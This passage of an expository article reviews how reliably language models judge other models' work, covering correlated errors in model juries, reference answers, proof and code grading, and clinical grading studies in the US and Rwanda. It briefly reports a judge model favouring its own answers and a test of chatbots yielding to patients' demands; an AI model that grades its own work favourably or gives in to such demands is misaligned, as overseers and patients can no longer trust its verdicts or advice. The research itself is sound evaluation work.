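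Most juries fall somewhere between. Let *r* be the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Averaging *n* independent judges divides the random variation in their error rate by *n*. Correlated errors multiply what is left by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, because each judge's errors partly repeat those of the other *n* − 1. The jury therefore carries as much information as this many independent judges:

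effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

With five judges and *r* = 0.6, the effective number of independent judges is 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5. With a hundred such judges it would be less than 1.7, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated this for several juries on the same 400 RewardBench pairs.

| Jury | Judges | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority |
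|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five small models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

If the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were independent, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. It was right 93.3% of the time, little better than one of them alone. Using models from three companies did not help, since the errors of frontier models from different providers were about as correlated as those of the Gemini models with one another. The effective number measures how much independent evidence a jury holds, but the jury's accuracy also depends on how accurate its members are. Adding small models gave the largest effective number but a less accurate majority than the three strongest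 judges.

The 0.56 correlation probably overstates how much the judges share blind spots. When judges are right 92% of the time, even a few wrong reference labels produce many apparent shared errors. Suppose three judges make independent mistakes on 4% of pairs, and another 4% of the labels are wrong. Each judge will seem about 92% accurate, and their errors will correlate at about 0.46 even though they share no blind spots. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong labels had little effect, but they tested this on small open models that were wrong more than a third of the time anyway.

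Ignoring the correlation between judges' votes can also make a weak result look conclusive. If ten judges vote on 100 pairs of answers, an analysis that wrongly treats every vote as independent has 1,000 observations. Hossain and colleagues compared this with an analysis that counts each pair once. On one type of task, one system came out significantly better in 79% of their simulated tests when every vote was counted, but in only 52% when each pair was counted once.

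### What a jury can and cannot fix

A jury of models helps most when its members have different faults. If one of three judges favours output from its own model family, its vote decides the outcome only when the other two disagree. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) found a similar benefit from having a second model check the first. When a prompt contained a false appeal to authority, a checker from the same family raised a Qwen judge's accuracy only from 66.5% to 74%. A checker from another family did better than one from the same family on three of the four biases tested.

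Taking several votes from the same model improves accuracy little. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by Qwen3 models on LLMBar's tricky pairs. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest Qwen model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Combining votes from different model families with the same prompt did not make the errors independent either.

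Kohli tested nine model judges from seven families on 1,000 items that asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the majority label counted as correct. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by voting together. The actual jury reached 72.0%, and its best member alone scored 71.8%. On two other sets of items, the best member beat the jury by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the jury and the estimate for independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

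Some of those shared errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. Human annotators' errors were also far from independent. Their effective number on the same measure was 4.0 to 5.8, depending on the set of items, roughly twice the models' number.

Comparing a jury with its best member is also slightly unfair, since a developer without expert labels doesn't know which judge is best. On Kohli's first set, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so the jury was 4.5 points more accurate than a judge picked at random. A jury is therefore a reasonable way to guard against choosing a poor judge. Once the developer has identified the best judge, the gain nearly disappears. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge jury scored 89.61%, while the best single judge scored 89.55% at a third of the cost. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric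 Judges* (2026) took the median score of several judges on seven sets of items and never found a clear improvement over the most accurate single judge.

Developers can also estimate the reliability of each judge in a jury without human labels. The method in *Who can we trust?* weights judges using only the pattern of their comparisons, and it consistently beat plain averaging. The weights closely tracked how rarely a judge contradicts itself, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. This helps discount an erratic judge, but if all the judges consistently make the same mistake, it doesn't lower any judge's weight.

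Unanimity is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. Kohli's nine judges all gave the same verdict on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. Judges of that quality would almost never be unanimously wrong if their errors were independent. A developer who trusted the unanimous verdicts and sent all other items to experts would pay for 681 expert reviews and still accept wrong verdicts on about one in eleven of the unanimous items.

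## Judging work that needs knowledge the judge lacks

Developers usually measure a judge's agreement with experts on one set of work and then use the judge on another. The third premise is that the judge will agree with experts about as often on the second set as on the first. Llama 3.3 70B did worse as a judge on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, which is a reason to doubt this.

The usual reason for optimism about model judges is that checking work seems easier than doing it. Few people could find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 89 × 97 does. If judging were always like this, a model could reliably judge work it couldn't have produced.

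A multiplication is easy to check because the claim includes everything needed to test it. But if a chatbot tells a cook that soup keeps for ten days in the fridge, the cook has to know that the limit is three or four days, or look it up, to catch the mistake.

### Answers a judge can match

Some work can be tested without knowing the answer. A developer can run a program, and Lean, a proof assistant, can check that every step follows in a proof written for it. But experts mostly review work in ordinary language, where the closest equivalent is to compare the work with an answer already known to be right.

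Language models can grade final answers in mathematics well when they are given the correct answer. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from the team behind Google's Gemini Deep Think, used an automatic grader that extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with the correct one. The two can be written differently. For example, "all real numbers except −4" is the same answer as (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞). The grader gave the same verdict as human experts on 791 of 800 solutions.

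Law is a harder test because the answers are full sentences. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model judge marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, with the official answer to each in the judge's prompt. It agreed with human raters on 88.3% of the answers. The published counts give a kappa of about 0.74, compared with 0.88 between the two raters. The raters were two of the researchers, who could mark reliably without legal expertise because they had the official answers and the relevant documents.

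The judge rejected 10.8% of the answers although the humans accepted them, often because a correct answer left out detail. It accepted only 0.9% that the humans rejected. About one in 70 of its approvals was wrong, compared with more than a quarter of its rejections, so it makes sense to accept its approvals and have a person read what it rejects.

### When the judge can't answer the question itself

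In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much a judge's verdicts depend on its own knowledge. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full reference answers, which took about an hour each. One question, for example, is how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and had six models answer all 200. Three people then marked each of the 1,200 answers, failing any that was even partly wrong.

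Five of the six models also served as judges, so the researchers knew which questions each judge had answered correctly. They tested each judge with no reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, and with the expert's answer as the reference. The table gives kappa between the judges and the human markers when the judge had to tell a correct answer from an incorrect one.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
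|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

The stronger judges, GPT-4o and Llama, were a little better at checking answers than at producing them, since they still beat chance on questions they had got wrong. But the drop from 0.78 to 0.30 is very large. It happened mostly because the judges didn't know the answers, rather than because the questions are hard for anyone to mark. The same judges reached 0.83 and 0.92 on those questions when they were given the expert's answer.

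Giving a judge its own answer as a reference helped GPT-4o where that answer was right and probably hurt where it was wrong.

Marking one answer at a time was harder than choosing between two. Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.46 on questions it had got right and 0.16 on questions it had got wrong. With the expert's reference, kappa rose to 0.59 and 0.81 respectively. Sign-off also usually involves judging a single answer.

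These results explain how a judge can do well in a test and badly in use. Suppose a judge agrees with experts on 95% of answers to questions it can answer itself and on 60% of the rest. If it can answer 90% of the test questions, its measured agreement is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5%. If it can answer only half of the questions in use, its agreement falls to 77.5%.

The judges in the study date from 2024, and GPT-4o answered only 68% of the finance questions correctly. Newer models know more, so they should get fewer questions wrong, and the best of them far outscore GPT-4o on JudgeBench. These gains don't show that judging no longer depends on being able to answer the question, because developers also use newer judges on harder work. In July 2026 Kranti and Vajjala, in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, reported over-generous marking in tests covering three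 languages.

### What a reference can and cannot supply

A reference answer can let a weak judge outperform a stronger one that lacks it. On questions that each model had itself answered wrongly, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.63 with an expert's reference, while the much larger GPT-4o scored 0.30 without one. But the reference has to be correct. Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15 of the 40 GPT-4 answers that MT-Bench supplies as references for its mathematics and reasoning questions.

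Having a reference answer matters much more than who wrote it. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' kappa averaged 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had checked, and 0.69 with experts' references. The difference between the last two is within the margins of error, so an expert can check a model's draft instead of writing an answer from scratch.

The researchers also edited some references to make them wrong, and kappa fell to 0.21. The judges mostly followed the bad reference and marked correct answers wrong, though occasionally one overruled the reference and graded the answer correctly. A judge that overrules a bad reference may also overrule a good one. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examines how a judge's own knowledge causes it to fail when it grades against a reference.

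Reference answers suit questions with one right answer, but they can do harm when many answers are acceptable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had judges look for errors in news summaries. Showing the judges the original article made their complaints more accurate. Adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of that gain, probably because the judges treated harmless differences from the reference as errors.

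A judge needs the source documents to evaluate summaries and other text based on them. Kumar and colleagues describe a chatbot that retrieved three passages on the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then replied that they didn't contain enough information for an estimate. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When it was given the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price per square foot.

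On a test set of claims to check against sources, three judges averaged 57% to 59% accuracy without the source, where chance is 50%, and 78% to 80% with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but paying more did not make up for a missing source. When given only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source.

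A judge that lacks the material it needs can also make work worse. In one experiment by Kumar and colleagues, a model revised its answers after feedback from a judge that couldn't see the task. The share of requirements the answers met fell from 84% to 70%, while a model told to revise without feedback reached 87%. The researchers recorded 83 predictions before their tests, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the threshold they had set, so their measurements deserve more trust than the theory behind them.

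### Dietitians, psychologists and lawyers

Much expert advice has no single right answer. In Szymanski and colleagues' *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), ten dietitians, ten psychologists and GPT-4 each chose the better of two chatbot answers to questions in the specialists' own fields. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%. Telling it to act as an expert in the field raised the figures to 68% and 64%. Both were still below the rates at which the specialists agreed with one another, which were 75% for the dietitians and 72% for the psychologists.

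Lay users agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time. If the test had used their verdicts as its standard, GPT-4 would have matched the standard more often than the specialists agreed with one another.

When asked about specific qualities, GPT-4 and the dietitians agreed on which answer was more accurate only 56% of the time, but on which better met professional standards 80% of the time. GPT-4 and the psychologists agreed more often on accuracy (80%) than on professional standards (64%). Most of these percentages seem to be based on about ten or twenty judgments, so the differences between them are weak evidence.

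Judges newer than GPT-4 have done better in other professional fields. In *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025), a set of finance tasks, kappa between four LLM judges and three finance professionals ranged from 0.64 to 0.84. Those judges had reference answers and GPT-4 did not, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to better models. But *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that an LLM's marks on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber diverged substantially from those of a committee of the chamber's members.

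Missing knowledge doesn't explain every disagreement. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), a candidate in a Thai bar exam reached an acceptable conclusion without citing Section 1023/1, the provision that decided the case. One examiner gave the answer 1 mark for that reason, while the other two gave it 7 and 8. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5 to 6. All three models' written explanations mention the missing section, but the models, like the other two examiners, penalized the omission less than the strict examiner did. A reference answer that cites the section would not resolve this disagreement, but a rule on how many marks to deduct could.

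### Marking written proofs

Proofs are a good test of the checking argument because a reader can in principle verify each step without having found the proof. But Olympiad proofs are long, and one gap can invalidate everything after it.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* reports two tests of models as graders of mathematical proofs, with very different results. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro used a reference solution and marking guidelines to grade 840 proofs by 14 models. Its average mark for each model correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on the easier problems and 0.93 on the harder ones. In the second, models graded 1,000 proofs on a four-level scale from incorrect to correct, with no reference solution or guidelines. The best of them, OpenAI's o3, matched the experts on 54% of the proofs. The four grades were about equally common, so guessing would match 25%, and o3's kappa was about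 0.39.

Those tests differed in two ways. The first figures average 30 or more marks per model, so individual mistakes cancel out, and the grader in that test also had the expert's solution. The researchers recommend that their grader assist human markers, not replace them. They found that it sometimes missed errors in the overall logic and was too harsh on correct proofs that took an unusual route. Such harshness is to be expected from a judge that compares a proof with a reference, since a valid proof need not resemble the expert's.

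In *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), Olympiad medallists and mathematicians marked one full run from each of two Gemini models without seeing the automatic scores. Their marks were highly consistent with those scores, but the paper warns that the grader can be less accurate on proofs written by AI. *RefGrader*, which also used Gemini 2.5 Pro, found that the model reliably caught wrong proofs but was poor at deciding how much credit a partly correct one deserved. The model's marks were closer to the experts' when it first turned the reference solution into a rubric for each problem.

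In the newest comparison, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US Olympiad and inserted errors that should lower the mark by a chosen number of points. Two experts then marked the resulting 48 proofs from 0 to 7. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and came within one point 85% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.76. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the expert marks as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

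The gap may be wider on real proofs, because a damaged copy of the reference solution is easy to compare with the original line by line, while a contestant's own attempt may share nothing with it. However, 48 proofs from six problems is a small sample.

Ospanov and colleagues narrowed the gap with a method that has the model argue for each mark from 0 to 7, then judge how fair each argument is. The method makes more attempts at the marks that look most plausible. Its weighted kappa was 26.4% higher than that of the best earlier grader, and the model needed no retraining.

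Experts also disagree more about reasoning than about results. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a set of research-level problems, mathematicians who marked the same solutions agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was faulty. Expert marks are therefore a less consistent standard for testing how well a model judges arguments than how well it judges results.

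### Code and office work

Even software, which a developer can run, is hard to judge by tests alone. Tests cover only what their writer thought to test, and a project's maintainers also care whether a change is readable, fits the rest of the code and will be easy to alter later.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared automated tests with expert review in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, each with tests for a correct fix. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 fixes written by AI systems. They would not have merged roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their judgments. The adjustment mattered because they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written fixes that their projects had merged.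 The AI systems also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would.

The automatic grader here was a set of tests, not an LLM judge. An LLM judge could look for some of what the tests miss, such as duplicated code. It would also need to know the project's conventions and plans, which are often unwritten, to apply a maintainer's standard.

Office work has neither tests nor a single right answer. For GDPval (2025), OpenAI collected tasks, such as writing legal briefs and making spreadsheets, from 44 occupations and had experienced professionals compare AI and human work without knowing which was which. It also built an automated grader to predict their choices. The grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, and the professionals agreed with one another 71% of the time.

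At this level of expert agreement, a five-point gap in agreement can mean a larger gap in accuracy. Suppose each comparison has a better answer, nobody calls a tie, and mistakes are independent. Experts who agree with one another 71% of the time are then right about 82% of the time, and a grader that agrees with them 66% of the time is right about 75% of the time. OpenAI described its grader as less reliable than the experts and did not use it to replace them.

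### Which work a judge can check

A language model judges nearly as well as experts when it can check the work against a reference, such as an expert's answer or the document a summary describes, or when it knows the subject well enough to answer correctly itself. It does worse when it needs a fact that it doesn't know and hasn't been given, or when experts weigh faults by an unwritten standard. Better models know more facts, but they improve less at applying unwritten standards, because those standards aren't in the prompt and may not be in any text the model has read.

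Published agreement figures come disproportionately from the easier cases, because researchers who need a clear standard choose questions that have one. Krumdick and colleagues asked their experts for unambiguous questions, then dropped the 14% of answers on which the markers reached no verdict. That is sensible for measuring whether judges recognise correct answers, but a finance department has to deal with ambiguous cases too.

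Reference answers are also worth writing only when there are many answers to each question to grade. If an expert spends an hour on each of 160 references and 20 chatbots answer every question, she has covered 3,200 answers in 160 hours, or three minutes each. A hospital's discharge letters are all about different patients, so an expert would have to write each letter herself to provide a reference. For these letters, the judge can use the patient's records but has no reference answer.

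Judging new research is the extreme case, because nobody has the answer yet. Scientific American reported that when organisers tested AI systems on unpublished problems from working mathematicians, they paid experts to spend two days at Harvard marking the proofs. Some proofs were still borderline between having a minor flaw and failing.

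## Grading clinical answers

Medicine is a hard test for language model judges, because a judge can agree with physicians on a benchmark and then have to grade answers to quite different questions in a clinic. Some clinical questions, such as the usual dose of an antibiotic, have an answer that a judge can recall or look up. But good advice also depends on the patient, what the clinic can offer and how much risk is acceptable, and clinicians often disagree about these.

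### HealthBench's grader

The best-known evidence that a model can grade medical answers comes from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for grading the replies. A criterion might require the reply to ask whether the user is pregnant. GPT-4.1 then checks the reply against one criterion at a time. Because each conversation has its own criteria, the grader has something close to a reference answer.

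OpenAI checked the grader against physicians on 34 criteria that recur across conversations, using macro F1. F1 for the verdict "met" is 2a / (2a + d), where a is the number of items both raters call met and d is the number on which they differ. Macro F1 is the average of this and the F1 for "not met". Suppose two physicians check 100 items, agree that 60 are met and 15 are not, and differ on 25. F1 is 120 / 145 = 0.83 for "met" and 30 / 55 = 0.55 for "not met", so macro F1 is 0.69. Their agreement rate is 75% and their kappa is about 0.37.

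*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.57 to 0.71 between the grader and physicians, and 0.57 to 0.73 among physicians. The grader therefore agrees with physicians nearly as well as they agree with one another, but this is weaker evidence of good judgment because physicians agree only moderately. When physicians disagreed, it is also hard to say who was right. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that 94.1% of cases had exactly two physician graders, so most disagreements were one against one.

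Results from benchmarks in other languages are similar but not uniform. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, two groups of physicians reached an average macro F1 of 0.772 with each other. GPT-5.1 reached 0.759 with the physicians, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B reached 0.777. If a small model can apply the criteria as well as GPT-5.1, most of the medical knowledge is probably in the criteria. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, tested model graders on 52 of the original English cases. The graders agreed less with physicians (0.667 to 0.674) than physicians did with one another (0.728).

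Average scores hardly depend on which strong model grades the answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), replacing GPT-4.1 with o3 as the grader moved one system's average accuracy score only from 0.644 to 0.650, though both are OpenAI models. Graders agree much less on individual pairs of answers. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) compared o3's HealthBench answers with versions to which another model had added errors. Three strong graders from different model families all gave the same verdict (win, loss or tie) on only 37.7% of the pairs.

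Grading against a list of criteria also misses errors that no criterion covers, such as an invented fact. In *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, Google's small model Gemma 3n scored 0.110 on HealthBench questions and its sibling Gemma 4 scored 0.038 with the same prompt. But when a judge looked specifically for dangerous advice in answers to 312 questions from Kenya, it flagged 11 of Gemma 3n's answers and one of Gemma 4's. Gemma 3n's mistakes included a syphilis treatment at about a tenth of the correct dose. The HealthBench score rose mostly with how complete an answer was, so the more dangerous model scored higher. The exact counts of dangerous answers are provisional because another model, not a clinician, checked the flags, though it found most of them genuine.

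### Questions that physicians asked at work

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on questions that US physicians had typed into OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, during one week in June 2026. A model lightly reworded each of the 620 questions to protect privacy, and the researchers collected answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Then 149 practising physicians made 1,156 comparisons, each between two answers to a question in their own specialty, without knowing which systems had written them. They rated which answer was more accurate, more useful for care, better sourced, easier to verify and more complete, on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

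The physicians preferred OpenEvidence on all five qualities. On accuracy, its win difference (the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost) was about +25 points. Claude and Gemini scored about −2, and GPT-5.5, which came last on every quality, scored −21.

Feng and colleagues counted two ratings within one point of each other as agreement. By that measure, two physicians who rated the same pair of answers agreed 74% to 77% of the time, depending on the quality being rated. Two physicians rating at random would agree 71% of the time if each chose "about equal" 45% of the time, "somewhat better" 20% of the time for each answer and "much better" 7.5% of the time for each. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the qualities and 0.09 on how easy an answer was to verify. Because the physicians often disagreed about single pairs,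 their ranking of the systems is more reliable than their ratings of any one pair.

Feng and colleagues then gave the same pairs to the three general-purpose models as judges. The judges mostly agreed with the physicians about the best system but not about the order of the others. Comparing four systems on five qualities gives 30 pairs of systems, six for each quality. The last column below shows how many of these each judge ordered as the physicians did, calculated from its average tau and assuming no ties.

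| Judge | Average Kendall's tau with the physicians | Pairs in the physicians' order, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 |
| Jury | −0.067 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 |

Random rankings would get 15 of the 30 pairs right on average. A judge that puts the right system first on a quality orders at least three of that quality's six pairs correctly, so its tau there can't fall below zero. Because their average taus are negative, GPT-5.5 and the jury must each have put the wrong system first on at least one quality.

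GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and usefulness. Physicians ranked those answers last, so this is self-preference. The cause is less clear, but GPT-5.5's answers were the shorter of the two in 83% of pairs, so it may simply favour concise writing. Combining the models into a jury did not remove the bias.

The taus are imprecise because Feng and colleagues ranked only four systems, so reversing one pair on one quality moves a judge's average by 0.067. The physicians' accuracy scores for Claude and Gemini also differ by only 0.6 points, far inside the margin of error, so a judge that reversed those two did not clearly make a mistake. Placing GPT-5.5 anywhere but last is more likely a mistake.

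The judges also worked under unfavourable conditions, with no examples and only minimal reasoning. Feng and colleagues called them overconfident because their win differences were more extreme than the physicians'. This may be partly due to the prompt, which reserved ties for indistinguishable answers, whereas the physicians called Claude and Gemini equally accurate about 45% of the time. A better prompt might narrow the gap, and Feng and colleagues recommend substantial tuning and validation before anyone relies on such judges.

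Physicians also tended to favor longer answers. Claude's win difference on accuracy was +7 when its answer was longer and −21 when it was shorter. For GPT-5.5 on completeness, the figures were +29 and −41. Longer answers often contain more, so some of this preference is deserved, but it is harder to justify for accuracy. Judges and physicians agreed most on completeness, where both tended to prefer the longer answer, so their agreement may partly reflect a shared bias.

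OpenEvidence's role matters more for the ranking of the systems than for the test of the model judges, which were given the same pairs as the physicians. The company supplied the questions, emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians and paid those who took part. Only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted finished. None of the researchers were affiliated with OpenEvidence, and they fixed their analysis in advance. OpenEvidence also came first on 187 questions from HealthBench and among physicians with no OpenEvidence account, by smaller margins. Still, physicians may ask OpenEvidence the kinds of question it handles well.

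A study by Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues, also from June 2026, found that general-purpose models beat specialised tools, including OpenEvidence. As Feng and colleagues point out, it used questions put to an organisation's ChatGPT, and 12 physicians from one institution scored each answer separately. Experts' verdicts can therefore depend on the source of the questions and the rating method. A developer who validates a judge on one study's questions has little reason to expect the same agreement with experts on the other's.

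### Health workers' questions in Rwanda

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, July 2026) tested judges in a setting further from the usual benchmarks. Rwandan community health workers wrote simulated requests for clinical advice, and five language models and local clinicians answered them. Six Rwandan general practitioners with three to five years' experience then rated 524 question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, possible harm, understanding of the local context and demographic bias. Two practitioners rated each answer and discussed any scores more than a point apart.

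Five models judged the answers using the same criteria, four examples of human scores and an instruction to ignore length. Williams and colleagues counted a judge as matching the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its average score was within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 matched them on four of the 11 criteria, the medical model MedGemma on three, GPT-5 on two, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model, on none. Gemini was too lenient on eight criteria and GPT-5 too harsh on eight.

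Agreement on individual answers was low. The mean weighted kappa was 0.22 between a model and a clinician, 0.32 between two clinicians, and 0.53 between two models. The clinicians' agreement was helped by earlier discussions that had narrowed their differences. The models agreed far more with one another than with the clinicians, as one would expect if they shared errors. The best jury matched the clinicians on five criteria, but Williams and colleagues had set its weights to fit those same clinicians' scores. A jury with equal weights matched them on one criterion.

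No judge or jury matched the clinicians on demographic bias. Nearly all the judges gave every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians saw bias in some. All the judges except GPT-5 were also too lenient about irrelevant content, although they were better at noticing when an answer left out something important. Gemini and Claude favoured longer answers much more than the clinicians did, despite the instruction. An answer one standard deviation longer had 3.4 times the odds of a higher score from Gemini, 2.6 times from Claude and 1.2 times from the clinicians. Claude had one of the largest length biases even though its scores matched the clinicians' best on average.

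The clinicians favoured answers written by other clinicians, which had 2.65 times the odds of a higher rating. This bias was stronger than any model's bias towards its own family. Williams and colleagues don't treat every disagreement as the judge's mistake, because there was no independent standard of correctness and a model may sometimes be closer to the truth than a clinician. They also used one simple prompt, and adding Rwandan guidelines might have helped.

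Four of the five judges' scores were further from the clinicians' when the answers were in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language, though the change was uncertain for Gemini. MedGemma's gap grew most, by 0.24 points, while GPT-OSS's shrank by 0.13 points. Combining the models mostly cancelled out the effect of language.

The clinicians received about $9.17 per answer, while Claude, the most expensive judge, cost about $0.12. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, the source of the questions, estimates the cost of checking the answer to one question per working day from each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers. Even at a tenth of the clinicians' rate, the total would exceed $13 million a year. Claude could check the same 15 million or so answers for about $1.8 million.

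A sample of answers is enough to measure average quality. Clinicians paid their full rate could grade 1,000 answers a month for about $110,000 a year. Human grading becomes unaffordable when someone wants every answer checked, which is also when a model judge's individual mistakes matter most.

HealthBench's grader did much better than the judges in the Rwandan study when both were measured against physicians. Williams and colleagues point to the criteria as a likely reason. HealthBench's criteria are yes-or-no checks for whether a reply contains a particular thing, while the Rwandan rubric scores a general quality from 1 to 5. A judge using that rubric has to apply its own standard of what medical consensus or demographic bias looks like in Rwanda, which may differ from the local clinicians' standard.

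### Tasks on which judges match clinicians

Model judges can agree very closely with clinicians when a task requires observation rather than opinion. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether chatbots in simulated emergency visits gave in to patients' demands. Two physicians rated 95 conversations and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.936, while a panel of three model judges reached 0.957 with one physician and 0.936 with the other. The panel was worse at recognising when a chatbot had avoided the issue. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 had a precision of at least 0.95 against a clinician on narrow tasks such as listing the diagnoses in an answer.

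Language models also do well at judging summaries of patients' records. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, o3-mini scored clinical summaries with a rubric that researchers had already validated for human raters. Its scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the human raters' scores, where 1 means identical scores, and each evaluation took 22 seconds.

Some studies report a match on harder work, and these deserve a closer look:

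- In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a jury's scores for health assistants were within one point of clinicians' 79% to 93% of the time. On the quality of triage, the jury reached 84% and clinicians reached 70% with one another. Counting near misses as agreement flatters both figures, but it doesn't explain why the jury did better.
- *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) had expert panels and a jury score 300 diagnoses, and a second human panel rescore 30 cases. The jury agreed more closely with the expert panels than the second panel did, although 30 cases make a small yardstick.
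- For MedHELM, a large set of medical tasks, Li, Akhtar and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.47 between a jury and clinicians, and 0.43 between clinicians.

These results are evidence for the first premise in medicine, though the MedHELM match is weaker evidence because the clinicians agreed so little with one another.

### How often researchers check a judge against clinicians

Many medical studies use a language model as a judge without checking it. Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 49 studies and found that 13 involved no human experts, while the rest involved a median of three. Of the 49 studies, 36 did not test for any kind of bias, and only one tested for demographic bias, the criterion that every judge failed in the Rwanda study.

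The larger review by Li and colleagues covered 134 studies. It summarised agreement rates from 13 of them, kappas from ten and correlations from 13, so these summaries drew on at most 36 studies. The median agreement rate was 0.83 and the median kappa was 0.78. Both may be too high, because researchers whose judge agreed poorly with clinicians had less reason to publish the figure.

Reported agreement also depends on how a study counts it. In one study from that review, a judge matched at least one of the experts 83% of the time but matched the majority only 51% of the time. When experts disagree, almost any verdict will match one of them. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), which describes a system that writes case reports on rare diseases, based its validation on 30 assessments and counted scores up to two points apart as agreement. It also reports chance-corrected figures, but 30 assessments are too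 few to estimate either measure precisely.

### Which clinical criteria a judge can assess

A judge can agree with clinicians well overall but much less on some criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on chatbots' replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. A jury of models reached an overall kappa of 0.74 with the clinicians' consensus, but kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 for "Embellishes" to 0.97 for "No Referral". Judging whether a reply embellishes a delusion takes more interpretation than checking whether it refers the user to professional help.

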